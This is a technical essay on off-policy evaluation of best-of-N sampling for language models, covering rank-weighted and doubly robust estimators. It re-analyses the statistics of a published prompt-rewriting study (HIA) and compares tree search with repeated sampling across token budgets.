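Off-policy evaluation means estimating one policy's value from data that a different policy produced. *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization* (Dudík, Erhan and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a website that records whether a visitor clicked on the advertisement it showed, but has no such data for the ones it didn't show. Doctors have the same problem when they see how a patient responded to one treatment and want to know about another.

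The direct method trains a model to predict rewards and averages the model's predictions over the new policy's choices. Its accuracy depends on those predictions, which may be poor for choices that were rare in the log.

Inverse propensity weighting uses the observed rewards instead, and gives more weight to choices that the new policy would make more often:

V̂ = (1/n) Σ<sub>i</sub> [ π(y<sub>i</sub>|x<sub>i</sub>) / π<sub>log</sub>(y<sub>i</sub>|x<sub>i</sub>) ] × r<sub>i</sub>

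Suppose a service randomly gave 80% of users a short answer and 20% a long one, and the evaluator wants to estimate what share of users would be satisfied if everyone got a long one. Each long answer gets a weight of 1/0.2 = 5 and each short answer a weight of 0. If the log has 1,000 users and 140 of the 200 who got long answers were satisfied, the estimate is 5 × 140 / 1,000 = 0.70. The estimate is unbiased, but it relies on only 200 of the 1,000 records. If the service had never given long answers, the log would contain no evidence about them.

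The doubly robust estimator combines these two methods. It starts from the predicted value and adds a weighted correction for the prediction errors on the logged responses. Dudík and colleagues show that it is unbiased if either the reward predictions or the logging probabilities are right.

All of these estimates depend on how the log was collected. Douglas and Persson (2026), in *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation*, describe a trade-off for companies that can choose what to log. Showing mostly high-reward options reduces noise, but the log may then miss options a new policy would choose.

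Best-of-N can only choose responses that the reference model could give, so the log covers the right range of responses. But weighting a logged response requires the probability of the complete response under both policies, which the manufacturer's text-only interface doesn't provide.

### Replacing the probabilities with a rank

Schweisthal and colleagues solve this problem by using the known selection rule. The earlier formula of Beirami and colleagues for the probability that a response wins best-of-N depends only on F and F⁻, the chances that a new draw scores no higher or strictly lower. Dividing by the reference model's own probability, F − F⁻, gives the weight:

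w<sub>N</sub>(y) = [ F(y)<sup>N</sup> − F⁻(y)<sup>N</sup> ] / [ F(y) − F⁻(y) ]

When ties are negligible, this becomes N × F<sup>N−1</sup>, or 2F at N = 2, the same factor between 0 and 2 as before. A response at the 75th percentile has a weight of 1.5 for best-of-2 but only 0.21 for best-of-16, because best-of-16 would usually draw a response with a higher score.

To estimate F, the evaluator takes extra responses to the same prompt from the same model and calculates the fraction that the logged response outscores. These extra responses need proxy scores but no true rewards, so no driver has to see them. If the logged response outscores three of four extra responses, the estimated weight at N = 2 is 2 × 3/4 = 1.5.

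For larger N, raising an estimated F to a power would introduce bias. Schweisthal and colleagues therefore compute the share of all subsets of N − 1 extra responses in which the logged response would win, and multiply it by N. A counting formula makes this quick and handles identical responses. The method needs at least N − 1 extra responses per prompt, so one is enough for best-of-2.

With one extra, the logged response and the extra form a pair, and the logged one is equally likely to win or lose. If it loses, the winner's reward is unknown, so the weight is 0. If it wins, the evaluator knows the true reward of the best-of-2 response and gives it a weight of 2 to make up for the winners whose rewards are missing.

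If the manufacturer has already stored spare responses, this takes no new queries. Otherwise, one extra response for each of 4,000 logged questions would cost about $176 at the earlier price of 4.4 cents per query and would need no new grading.

### Adding a reward prediction

Schweisthal and colleagues then add a reward predictor to reduce the noise. For each prompt, their estimate is

ψ<sub>N</sub> = v̂<sub>N</sub> + ŵ<sub>N</sub> × (r − r̂)

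where v̂<sub>N</sub> is the average predicted reward of the winner over all subsets of size N, ŵ<sub>N</sub> is the rank weight, r is the observed reward of the logged response and r̂ is its predicted reward. The logged response and the extras together form the pool for v̂<sub>N</sub>. The average of ψ<sub>N</sub> over prompts is the estimated policy value.

Suppose a predictor relies on the proxy score and predicts rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 for the four responses from the first example. Only one of the responses, chosen uniformly at random, has an observed reward. The other three are the extras.

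| Logged response | Observed reward | Predicted reward | Weight at N = 2 | Prediction only | Weights only | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Score 2 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.07 |
| Score 3 | 1 | 0.6 | 1.33 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 1.20 |
| Score 4 | 0 | 0.8 | 2 | 0.67 | 0 | −0.93 |
| Average | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The value of best-of-2 for these responses is 0.50, as the subset average showed. Both estimators that use the observed reward give exactly 0.50 on average, although the estimate for a single prompt can be far off and even negative. Using the prediction alone gives 0.67 every time, because the predictor makes the same mistake as the scorer, and more prompts of this kind would not reduce that error.

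In this example, the bad predictor makes the doubly robust estimate noisier than the estimate that uses only the weights. With perfect predictions of 0, 1, 1 and 0, the doubly robust estimate would be 0.50 whichever response was logged, so it would have no noise.

Ordinary doubly robust estimation protects against errors in either the predictions or the weights. Here the weights are correct on average by construction, so the estimator is unbiased however poor the predictor is. Schweisthal and colleagues prove this for any fixed number of extras that is at least N − 1. The evaluator must fit the predictor and choose the scorer on data separate from the log, because the predictor's errors would look too small on rewards it was fitted to.

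The same pool of extra responses serves every N, which saves queries and makes the comparison paired. The method also extends to human preferences. If a log records which of two independent reference-model responses a user preferred, we can estimate best-of-N's win rate against a single response by giving the first response its rank weight.

### How much of the log still counts

As N grows, most logged responses get almost no weight, and the estimate relies on a few high-scoring ones. A standard measure of the resulting loss of precision is the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted responses that would give about the same precision. As a fraction of the number of logged responses, it equals the square of the average weight divided by the average of the squared weights.

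Without ties, F is spread evenly between 0 and 1 for a response from the reference model. The average weight is then

∫₀¹ N F<sup>N−1</sup> dF = 1

and the average squared weight is

∫₀¹ N² F<sup>2N−2</sup> dF = N² / (2N − 1)

The effective share is therefore (2N − 1)/N². The last column shows this share of 3,973 prompts, the size of the log in Schweisthal and colleagues' experiments.

| N | Effective share of the log | Effective number of prompts out of 3,973 |
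|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 3,973 |
| 2 | 75% | 2,980 |
| 4 | 44% | 1,738 |
| 16 | 12% | 481 |
| 256 | 0.8% | 31 |

A log of single responses is therefore most informative about small budgets. Schweisthal and colleagues measured an effective size of about 25 at N = 256, below the 31 in the table. With only 511 extras per prompt, the estimated weights vary more than the exact ones, and accounting for this lowers the theoretical figure to about 23.

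At N = 2, a small pool also reduces precision somewhat. With M extras per prompt, the effective share is 3M/(4M + 2), which is 50% for one extra, 71% for ten, and approaches 75% as M grows. Beyond ten extras, another query adds very little precision.

The effective share is only a rough guide to the noise in the doubly robust estimate, because that noise also depends on the prediction errors. The effective share doesn't apply when every stored response has a true reward. In that case, with 512 graded responses per prompt, the subset average can evaluate best-of-256 quite precisely.

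### Choosing N, with one response as the fallback

Schweisthal and colleagues propose two rules for choosing N from such estimates. One, Value Maximization, picks the N with the highest estimated value. With nine candidates and some very noisy estimates, the highest estimate may be high only by luck.

Safe Improvement is more cautious. For each N above 1, it estimates the improvement over a single response and computes a lower confidence bound. It then picks the N with the highest bound, but stays at N = 1 if no bound is above zero. The bounds account for the number of candidates, so with a large enough log, the chosen policy has at least a 95% chance of being no worse than a single response.

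If best-of-2 is the only alternative, the rule is to use it when its estimated gain exceeds about 1.645 standard errors. Suppose a single response is right 90% of the time, correctness is nearly unrelated to the proxy ranking, and the log has 3,973 prompts and many extras. With weights alone, the standard error of the gain is about 0.87 percentage points, so the estimated gain must be at least 1.4 points. A doubly robust estimate that predicts 0.9 for every response reduces the standard error to 0.27 points and the required gain to about 0.45. Even a crude predictor helps, because the estimator no longer weights a large reward that nearly all responses share.

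### How accurate the estimates were

Schweisthal and colleagues first tested the method on artificial data, where they could calculate the true values. A simulated model had 24 possible responses, including eight poor ones with a combined probability of 4%. Both the scorer and the reward predictor overrated these eight. The researchers simulated 300 logs of 4,096 records each.

| N | Estimator | Bias | Width of the 95% interval | Intervals containing the true value |
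|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Prediction only | 0.049 | 0.003 | 0% |
| 8 | Weights only | 0.002 | 0.097 | 94.0% |
| 8 | Doubly robust | 0.001 | 0.052 | 94.7% |
| 256 | Prediction only | 0.369 | 0.004 | 0% |
| 256 | Weights only | 0.002 | 0.377 | 88.7% |
| 256 | Doubly robust | 0.003 | 0.455 | 94.0% |

At N = 8, adding predictions to the weights (the doubly robust method) nearly halved the width of the interval. Weighting alone would have needed about 3.5 times as many logged prompts to produce an interval that narrow. At N = 256, the doubly robust interval was wider than the weighted one, because best-of-256 mostly returned responses that the predictor overrated. An interval 0.455 wide is of little use for a reward between 0 and 1. The prediction-only intervals were extremely narrow and never contained the true value.

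The more realistic test used GSM8K with three small reference models (Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3.5-4B) and two scorers, OASST and Skywork. For each question, Schweisthal and colleagues revealed to the estimators the true reward of only one of the 512 stored responses. They used 3,500 questions to fit the reward predictor and 3,973 as the log, and repeated the random choice of the revealed reward 500 times. They used the hidden rewards to check the estimates.

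Both estimators that used the revealed rewards were almost unbiased, and at most budgets their 95% intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time. At N = 256, however, the doubly robust intervals contained it in only 75% to 90% of repetitions, depending on the model and scorer. The weighted intervals contained it in 92% to 95% of repetitions but were 0.63 to 0.74 wide. The narrower doubly robust intervals therefore overstate the method's precision at N = 256.

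The prediction-only intervals never contained the true value for N of 4 or more. But at N = 256, the prediction-only estimate had the smallest typical error in all six combinations. For Qwen3.5-4B with OASST, its root-mean-square error was 0.018, compared with 0.058 for the doubly robust estimate and 0.187 for the weighted one. With an effective sample of about 25 prompts, the noise in an unbiased estimate can easily exceed a moderate bias. At smaller budgets the noise is much lower, so the bias matters more.

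### When a single response was best

Qwen3.5-4B with OASST is the hardest case for a selection rule, because every N above 1 gave lower accuracy than a single response. The table shows the results when Schweisthal and colleagues used each rule to choose N from the log and then evaluated that N on the 1,319 separate test questions. The harm rate is the share of 100 repetitions in which the chosen N did worse than a single response.

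| Rule | Average change in accuracy (points) | Harm rate | Median N chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always N = 256 | −1.50 | 100% | 256 |
| Highest predicted value | −0.28 | 100% | 4 |
| Value Maximization, weights only | −0.84 | 77% | 32 |
| Value Maximization, doubly robust | −0.82 | 73% | 64 |
| Safe Improvement, weights only | 0.00 | 1% | 1 |
| Safe Improvement, doubly robust | −0.19 | 14% | 1 |

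Choosing the highest estimate usually did harm, even though the estimates were nearly unbiased. The fallback prevented most of this harm. It worked better with the simpler weighted estimator, probably because the doubly robust intervals were too narrow at the largest budgets, which made some harmful choices look like clear improvements. The doubly robust version's 14% harm rate is well above the intended 5%, a limit that holds in theory only as the log becomes large. Adding N = 512 to the candidates raised that rate to 33%, while the weighted version's rate stayed at 1%.

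The weighted estimator was safe largely because its noise tended to keep N at 1, which loses accuracy when more responses would help. For the same model with the Skywork scorer, N = 256 improved accuracy by 3.11 points. Safe Improvement gained 2.23 of those points with the doubly robust estimator and only 0.38 with weights alone. For Gemma-2-2B with Skywork, the corresponding gains were 20.57 and 16.17 points out of a possible 23.71.

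An evaluator limited to two queries avoids much of this problem by leaving out the budgets for which the log has almost no data. A doubly robust estimate with a fallback is then a reasonable choice, though it is worth checking that the weighted estimate points in the same direction.

### What the log has to match

These guarantees assume that the logged response and the extras come from the same model with the same settings. This assumption can fail unnoticed. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) tracked 189 model endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, on 29 of the endpoints. Two of the providers would not give details when asked. A response logged in the spring and extras collected in the autumn may therefore come from different models with the same name.

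The ranks provide a partial check on whether the logged responses and the extras were generated the same way. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) compares one response from a provider with several from a trusted copy of the model. If the models are identical, the provider's response is equally likely to have any rank. Similarly, logged responses should on average be at the 50th percentile of the extras. With 3,973 prompts, the standard error of that average is about half a point, so an average of 52 would be a clear warning. It would also raise the average weight at N = 2 from 1 to 1.04, which could make the weighted estimate almost 4 points too high for a model with 90% accuracy. The check can miss changes that don't affect the proxy scores.

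The stored responses also need to be sampled at the temperature the method would use. Chen and colleagues found that the best temperature for one of their models was 0.2 with one response and 0.8 with a hundred, because varied responses help only if the method can choose among them. Responses sampled at 0.2 can show how well best-of-2 performs at that temperature, but best-of-2 might perform better at a higher one.

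The logged response must also be an ordinary draw, because responses already selected by best-of-4 would rank too high. Missing feedback can also bias the estimate. If the assistant is right 90% of the time, but drivers rate 5% of the right answers and 20% of the wrong ones, only 69% of the rated answers would be right. A larger log would have the same bias. The prompts should also resemble those the method will receive, since a log of navigation questions is weak evidence about performance on tyre pressure questions.

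A method that rewrites prompts does not meet these conditions even at N = 1, because the rank weight applies only to responses to the same prompt. If an instruction requires a safety warning before every answer and the stored answers contain no warnings, no weighting can estimate how drivers would react to the warnings.

A different kind of log, which records a reward only for the prompt the old system chose, could help. *Prompt Optimization with Logged Bandit Data* (Kiyohara, Cao and colleagues, 2025) uses such logs and treats the choice of prompt as the action. With these logs, ordinary weighting works only if the old system had some chance of choosing every prompt the new one would use. If the manufacturer assigned two instructions to drivers at random and recorded the probabilities, for instance, it could evaluate any rule for choosing between those two, but not a rule that uses a third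 instruction. The paper's method relaxes this requirement by sharing rewards among prompts that produce similar sentences, though the log must still contain sentences like those the new prompts would produce.

Stored complete responses also can't be used to simulate an adaptive search, which would need continuations or revisions that the log doesn't contain. To compare best-of-2 with a prompt rewriter, researchers can use the log for the results of best-of-2 and of a single response. For the rewriter, they still need to generate and grade at least one new response per prompt, preferably with the same prompts and model version.

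## A published one-query comparison re-examined

In August 2025, Nakamura and colleagues published a comparison of prompt rewriting methods with a budget of one response query per prompt. Their own method, HIA (Heuristic-Guided Inference-time Alignment), adds a prefilter to a prompt optimiser, and they report that the prefilter improved success by as much as 29%. The paper gives enough detail to check much of the comparison. The recalculations below do not appear in the paper.

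### How HIA works

The user supplies a prompt and a goal. In one example, the owner of a medical spa asks how to use a body-treatment device on a client, and the goal is a coherence level of 4, the highest on the scale. The optimiser receives the prompt, the goal and a description of the scale, and writes 128 rewordings. Its instructions are to keep the user's intent and not to mention the goal levels.

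The prefilter then scores all 128 rewordings. It uses only the reworded prompt and the name of the response model to predict what level the response would reach, whereas an ordinary reward model scores an actual response. HIA sends the rewording with the most promising prediction to the response model. In the spa example, the selected rewording asked for "step-by-step, clear, and logically organized instructions".

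A second set of reward models, the graders, assigns the finished response the levels used in the evaluation. With a larger budget, HIA sends several of the top rewordings and returns the response with the best grade.

The prefilter uses one scorer per attribute. Each scorer has 396 million parameters, while the response model has 70.6 billion. Nakamura and colleagues call HIA tuning-free because it leaves the response model unchanged, but they trained each scorer on 100,000 to 200,000 samples. They note that a prefilter for many response models would need training samples from many of them, which can be expensive. The car manufacturer might therefore have to train a new prefilter each time it changed providers.

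### The goal-matching task

The experiment had two domains. In HelpSteer, named after a set of human-rated responses, the attributes are verbosity, coherence and complexity, each scored from 0 to 4. In the political domain, they are agreement with left, centre and right ideologies, each scored from 0 to 5. The graders for the political domain were trained on Reddit posts. For each prompt, the researchers picked one, two or three attributes at random and drew a target level for each, with all levels equally likely.

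Some of these goals are strange. A coherence level of 0 means the response should be gibberish, and a goal with three political attributes can require text that is strongly left-wing and strongly right-wing at once. The researchers also left out helpfulness and correctness because their reward models for these were too noisy, so a response can match its goal perfectly and still be wrong.

Three metrics compare the response's levels with the goal. Goal completion is the share of responses that match every target exactly. Maximum error is the largest gap on any attribute, and Euclidean distance is the square root of the sum of the squared gaps. If the goal is verbosity 4 and complexity 2, and the response scores 3 and 4, it does not complete the goal, its maximum error is 2 and its distance is √5, or about 2.24.

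The simplest baseline sends the original prompt. The next sends a randomly chosen rewording, so it is the natural comparison for HIA. The researchers also tested two searches over rewordings, in which the optimiser receives its earlier attempts and their scores before writing more. Beam search keeps two rewordings at each of two steps, and greedy search keeps one at each of four. Each search ran once with random choice and once with the prefilter.

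The open model Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct was both the optimiser and the response model. Each result is an average over three random seeds with 100 prompts each. The table shows goal completion, in percent, with one query. The first row is calculated from the scales.

| Method | HelpSteer, 1 attribute | HelpSteer, 2 | HelpSteer, 3 | Political, 1 attribute | Political, 2 | Political, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
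| Ignoring the goal | 20.0 | 4.0 | 0.8 | 16.7 | 2.8 | 0.5 |
| Original prompt | 21.7 | 4.0 | 0.3 | 17.7 | 3.3 | 0.0 |
| Random rewording | 24.0 | 4.5 | 0.7 | 17.0 | 3.7 | 0.0 |
| Prefiltered rewording | 31.0 | 6.3 | 2.3 | 20.7 | 3.3 | 0.0 |
| Beam search, random | 25.3 | 4.3 | 1.3 | 25.0 | 4.7 | 0.3 |
| Beam search, prefilter | 30.0 | 6.3 | 1.0 | 21.0 | 3.3 | 1.0 |
| Greedy search, random | 26.7 | 7.7 | 1.5 | 24.3 | 6.0 | 0.3 |
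| Greedy search, prefilter | 30.0 | 8.3 | 1.7 | 21.0 | 8.3 | 0.7 |

### What a method scores by ignoring the goal

With five equally likely targets, a response generated without the goal matches it 20% of the time, whatever the response's level. The political scale has six levels, so its chance rate is 16.7%. The original prompt scores close to these values in every column, as expected, because the response model never receives the goal.

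This makes the original prompt a weak baseline. A stronger one would add a fixed sentence to the prompt, such as "Give a very detailed answer", which needs no optimiser. The experiment didn't include such a baseline. The closest substitute is the random rewording, which reached 24.0% on HelpSteer with one attribute, only 4 points above chance with a standard error of about 2.5 points.

The low score may be partly due to the optimiser's instructions, which describe 5 as the maximum for every attribute and include an example with a verbosity goal of 5, although the HelpSteer scales stop at 4. An optimiser that took this literally would treat a target of 4 as slightly below the maximum.

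The prefiltered rewording reaches 31.0%, which is 11 points and more than three standard errors above chance. The complete method therefore steers responses towards the goal on HelpSteer.

The two distance metrics also have an implicit baseline, which is the score of a hypothetical method whose responses always land on the middle level of each scale, whatever the goal. With one HelpSteer attribute, the gap from the goal would be 2, 1, 0, 1 or 2, which averages 1.2. The table compares this method's maximum error with the paper's results. The political scale has no exact middle, so the table uses level 2.

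| Average maximum error | HelpSteer, 1 attribute | HelpSteer, 2 | HelpSteer, 3 | Political, 1 attribute | Political, 2 | Political, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the middle level | 1.20 | 1.60 | 1.78 | 1.50 | 2.03 | 2.29 |
| Original prompt | 1.43 | 2.04 | 2.57 | 1.74 | 2.37 | 2.82 |
| Prefiltered rewording | 1.24 | 1.87 | 2.44 | 1.54 | 2.14 | 2.57 |
| Best of all seven methods | 1.13 | 1.85 | 2.37 | 1.45 | 1.99 | 2.50 |

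With three attributes, no tested method gets near the imaginary one. The calculation still shows that a method can lower its average error by making responses less extreme rather than by following the goal, although responses that always land in the middle would be hard to write and nobody would want them. This matters because the prefilter improves the two distance metrics more consistently than it improves goal completion. In 18 comparisons with random choice, it lowered the maximum error 16 times and the Euclidean distance 17 times. We would need the average response level for each target level to tell whether the prefilter follows the goal or makes responses less extreme, and the paper doesn't report it.

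Two of the paper's three metrics provide the same evidence. With one attribute there is only one gap, so the maximum error and the Euclidean distance are equal, and the paper prints identical values for both.

### How certain the 29% gain is

The 29% is the relative increase from 24% to 31%, a difference of 7 percentage points. If each method ran on 300 prompts, and the two sets of results were independent, the 95% interval would be

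7 ± 1.96 × 100 × √(0.24 × 0.76/300 + 0.31 × 0.69/300) ≈ 7 ± 7.1

or about −0.1 to 14.1 points. The result is therefore compatible with no improvement and with one twice as large. It was also the largest gain in points among the 18 comparisons of goal completion, so a repeat would probably find a smaller one.

The paper reports the random rewording's result as 24.00 ± 4.32, where 4.32 is the standard deviation across the three seeds. Chance alone would give about the same spread, √(0.24 × 0.76/100) or 4.3 points, so the seeds don't seem to differ by more than sampling noise. The 4.32 describes the spread of single 100-prompt runs, not the uncertainty of their average.

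A few entries can't be averages of three full runs. Each run has 100 prompts, so its result is a whole-number percentage, and the average of three such results must end in .00, .33 or .67. Two of the entries that don't fit are 4.50 ± 1.50 and 1.50 ± 0.50. Two runs with results of 3% and 6% would produce the first, and two with results of 1% and 2% would produce the second, so a third run is probably missing from both.

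The headline result, 31.00 ± 3.00, may have the same problem. The other standard deviations in the table follow the formula that divides by the number of runs. Under that formula, no three whole numbers give this result, but two runs of 28 and 34 do. Runs of 28, 31 and 34 would also fit if this entry instead divided by one less than the number of runs. The 21.00 ± 1.00 for prefiltered beam search on the political task may also have this problem. If the 31% comes from only 200 prompts, the interval for the gain widens to about −1.0 to 15.0 points. A missing third run at 24%, the baseline's average, would have reduced the gain from 7 points to 4.7.

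These intervals are probably too wide because they don't account for the methods running on the same prompt sets. A paired analysis would, but it needs results for individual prompts, which the paper doesn't include. If Wang's rule for paired differences holds here and all three runs exist, the interval would extend from about 2 to 12 points, so a paired analysis of the same responses might show a clear improvement.

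The rest of the HelpSteer results also favour the prefilter, which increased goal completion in eight of nine comparisons. With one attribute, the average gain across the three procedures was 5.0 points. The interval for that gain is roughly 0.7 to 9.3 if the runs were independent and the headline entry had only 200 prompts.

On the political task, the prefilter raised goal completion in four comparisons, lowered it in four and made no difference in one. With one attribute, beam search fell from 25.0% to 21.0% and greedy search from 24.3% to 21.0%. Either drop could be due to chance, and the average change across the three procedures was −1.2 points, with an interval of about −5 to 3. Nakamura and colleagues say the trend is common to both domains and write of "definitive alignment improvement". The goal completion results fit that description much better on HelpSteer than on the political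 task.

### What one query leaves out

Counting queries suits the researchers' intended use, in which a small optimiser prepares prompts for a large commercial model. In the main experiment, however, the same model served as both optimiser and response model. Most of the generation happened before the query that the budget counts, since 128 rewordings of up to 256 tokens each could take 32,768 tokens, compared with at most 512 for the response.

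Real rewordings are shorter than the limit. The winning one in the spa example has 58 words, or perhaps 80 tokens. At that length, 128 rewordings take about 10,000 tokens, about the same as 20 full-length responses. At the earlier price of $40 per million output tokens for both steps, the rewordings would cost about 41 cents and the response about 2 cents.

Giving every method 128 optimiser calls doesn't make the comparison equal in computation either. The random baseline picks one rewording without looking at the others, so it would do just as well with only one. It therefore needs at most 768 output tokens, while HIA needs up to 33,280, about 43 times as many. For the same number of tokens, an evaluator could answer 43 random rewordings and use a reward model to choose the best response. This would be a much stronger competitor, but it would also use the response model far more, which matters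 if only that model is expensive to run. The main table's results all use the 70-billion-parameter optimiser, though an appendix compares others.

The budget for the search methods is also unclear. At the full budget, beam search makes four queries for each of two beams over two steps, and greedy search makes four queries at each of four steps, so both make 16. A budget of one query can't be divided this way. If "one query" means one per beam at each step, both searches made four queries per prompt, and their rows in the table should be compared with four random rewordings. If it means one in total, most of the search had no graded responses to learn from. Nakamura and colleagues do not explain which they meant.

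The random searches probably didn't return the best of four graded responses, unless the four nearly always had the same level. If a random rewording succeeds 24% of the time and prompts vary in difficulty as in Wang's model, the best of four responses would succeed about 42% of the time, but the random searches reached only 25.3% and 26.7% on HelpSteer. They could still have made four queries and returned only the last response. The score would then look like a one-query result even though the method used four queries.

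### Why random choice catches up

As the number of queries approached 16, the prefilter lost its advantage and random choice began to do better. This happened in both domains and on all three metrics, and it was clearest without search.

Nakamura and colleagues suggest two connected causes. The prefilter only approximates the grader, so the rewordings it ranks highest are not always the best. The random set is also more varied, which helps more when the method can try many rewordings and keep the best result. In the spa example, the prefilter's top five candidates all ask for a clear, organised, step-by-step guide. If one fails to produce the right level, the other four probably will too.

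A small calculation shows how the order can reverse. Suppose scores for random rewordings follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The prefilter raises the mean to 0.4 but reduces the standard deviation to 0.75.

| Queries | Expected best score, random | Expected best score, prefilter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.82 |
| 8 | 1.42 | 1.47 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 1.72 |

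The prefilter is clearly ahead at one and two queries, barely ahead at eight, and behind at 16. Its predictions are equally accurate in every row. These numbers are only an illustration, and the researchers didn't test their explanation directly. They could test it by measuring how much the grades vary within each set of 16, or by filling half of the 16 places with the candidates the prefilter ranks highest and half at random.

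*Inference-Aware Prompt Optimization for Aligning Black-Box Large Language Models*, by four of the same five researchers, found a related problem with a procedure that first chose the best instruction for a single response and then decided how many responses to draw. The procedure usually missed the best combination of instruction and number of responses. It did especially badly on summarisation, because some instructions that looked good with one response gained little from more. HIA's prefilter has the same weakness if it ranks rewordings by the typical response.

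### What a stronger repeat would need

The comparison between a random and a prefiltered rewording is a good one to repeat because it isolates the prefilter. Both methods use the same optimiser, response model and grader, and differ only in how the rewording is chosen. With one query and no search, the grader is not used to choose the response, which avoids the usual inflation of results when the same score is used for selection and grading. The researchers tested the prefilter with several procedures and two kinds of goal, and reported the budgets at which it stopped helping.

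The HIA paper appears to have no revised version, public code or published reply. In late 2025, co-author Shlomo Zilberstein's page on dblp, a computer science bibliography, listed it only as a preprint. The group did release code for *Inference-Aware Prompt Optimization for Aligning Black-Box Large Language Models*, but that paper doesn't cite HIA or test its prefilter.

Its evaluation is still a good example to follow. The researchers stored 128 responses from the same Llama model for every combination of instruction and question, then repeated each experiment 200 times on reshuffled data and compared methods with a paired test. This removes much of the noise from individual responses and from the split between training and test questions. However, all 200 repetitions used the same pool, so a significant result mainly shows that one method is better on that pool. For the mathematics task,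 the pool had only 316 questions.

For HIA, an evaluator could write 128 rewordings of each prompt and store a graded response to each one. The average of all 128 grades would give the random method's expected score without depending on which rewording happened to be picked, and the subset formula from the previous section would extend this to any larger number of random rewordings. The rewording the prefilter ranks highest would need several extra responses, because one response is a noisy measure of its quality. The evaluator could also use the stored grades to see how much better a perfect prefilter could do.

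Under Wang's rule, about 320 prompts would be enough to detect a real 7-point difference with 80% power, and about 630 to detect a 5-point difference. With 320 prompts, the evaluator would have to store about 41,000 responses. The later project generated nearly 17 million responses in about 2,000 GPU-hours, so at the same rate 41,000 would take about five GPU-hours, plus the time to write the rewordings.

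The repeat should include the fixed sentence that states the goal. It should also use a small optimiser, because that is the use that justifies counting only response queries. It should specify which prompt the grader reads, since the paper's formula pairs the response with the reworded prompt, while its sample code pairs it with the original. The choice could change the verbosity results, because the scale measures detail relative to what the prompt asks for. A long answer may be excessive for the original question but appropriate for a rewording that requests many examples.

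Finally, the researchers fine-tuned both the prefilter and the grader from the same small language model, ModernBERT, in a similar way and for the same attributes. The two may therefore share mistakes, such as treating numbered lists as a sign of coherence, and part of the gain would then be the inflation described earlier for prefilters that imitate the grader. To find out how much of the gain is real, people could rate the levels of a few hundred responses from each method without knowing which method produced them.

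## What low-budget results show about search

In the HIA experiment, the method that led with one query fell behind as the budget approached 16. Such reversals can happen under ordinary conditions. Suppose the true rewards of two methods' responses are normally distributed, with a mean of 0.50 and a standard deviation of 0.10 for method A, and a mean of 0.40 and a standard deviation of 0.20 for method B. A perfect selector returns the best of N responses.

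| N | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.400 |
| 2 | 0.556 | 0.513 |
| 4 | 0.603 | 0.606 |
| 16 | 0.677 | 0.753 |

As in the earlier illustration for HIA's prefilter, the method with more varied results gains more from extra queries. B overtakes A when

e<sub>N</sub> > (μ<sub>A</sub> − μ<sub>B</sub>) / (σ<sub>B</sub> − σ<sub>A</sub>)

where e<sub>N</sub> is the expected largest of N draws from a standard normal distribution. The right side is 1 here, and e<sub>N</sub> passes 1 between N = 3 and N = 4. With a selector whose score has a correlation of only 0.5 with the true reward, both methods gain half as much from selection, and B doesn't catch up until N is about 27.

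If A beats B in a test at N = 2, that is good evidence for using A with two queries. It is only weak evidence about N = 16, where B may still be better. This limit matters even more for search methods, because they use their early queries partly to collect information for later ones.

### Budget curves that cross

*Aligning Tree-Search Policies with Fixed Token Budgets in Test-Time Scaling of LLMs* (Miyamoto, Oba and Okazaki, 2026) compares repeated sampling with Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS). Repeated sampling generates complete solutions independently, while MCTS builds a tree of partial solutions. In each round, MCTS extends a branch that has scored well or has rarely been tried, and a reward model scores the new steps. Both methods return the finished answer with the highest score. The table shows Qwen3-32B's accuracy on the hardest level of MATH500 with repeated sampling, MCTS, and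 a version of MCTS that takes the remaining budget into account.

| Output tokens per problem | Repeated sampling | Ordinary MCTS | Budget-guided MCTS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 76.6% | 70.4% | 78.4% |
| 20,000 | 76.1% | 77.9% | 80.1% |
| 30,000 | 76.6% | 79.1% | 80.9% |

Ordinary MCTS is 6 points behind repeated sampling at the smallest budget and 2.5 points ahead at the largest. There are only 134 problems at this level, and each figure is an average of three trials. By Wang's rule, the standard error of a difference is between 2.1 and 3.6 points, so the early deficit is probably real, but the final lead could be due to chance. With two smaller models, ordinary MCTS stayed behind repeated sampling on these problems at all three budgets.

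The budget-guided version explores widely at first, then concentrates on finishing its best branches as the tokens run out. It scored higher than repeated sampling at every budget in the table, though by only 1.8 points at 10,000 tokens. Part of ordinary MCTS's deficit at low budgets may therefore come from a poor schedule rather than from search itself.

A tree search can also do worse than repeated sampling because it runs out of budget before finishing its answers. Miyamoto and colleagues tested a step-by-step version of another tree search, AB-MCTS, with a small Llama model on 60 competition problems. With 10,000 tokens per problem, it finished an average of 0.7 answers across all 60 problems, and its accuracy was zero. Repeated sampling finished 365 answers, or about six per problem, so even the smallest budget in this study allowed well over two responses per problem. *Wider or Deeper?*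 (2025) tested AB-MCTS with up to 128 generations per problem and found that it generally beat repeated sampling once the budget was large enough.

In the same study, Miyamoto and colleagues found that tree search did much better than repeated sampling on physics questions. At 30,000 tokens, Qwen3-32B reached 35.6% with ordinary MCTS and 24.2% with repeated sampling. But the researchers had no suitable reward model for physics, so they scored each partial solution by completing it five times and comparing the results with the reference answer. A deployed system would not have the reference answer, so this result shows what search could do with an unusually good scorer.

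Larger budgets can also put search at a disadvantage. *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the accuracy of beam search with two reasoning models, R1 and QwQ-32B, fell sharply once the beam size exceeded two. *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation via Learned Heuristics over Categorical Structure* (2026) compared methods at budgets from 2 to 128 generations. Beam search did well at small and moderate budgets but levelled off earlier than the paper's own method. A win for search at a low budget therefore predicts its performance at higher budgets no more reliably than a loss does.

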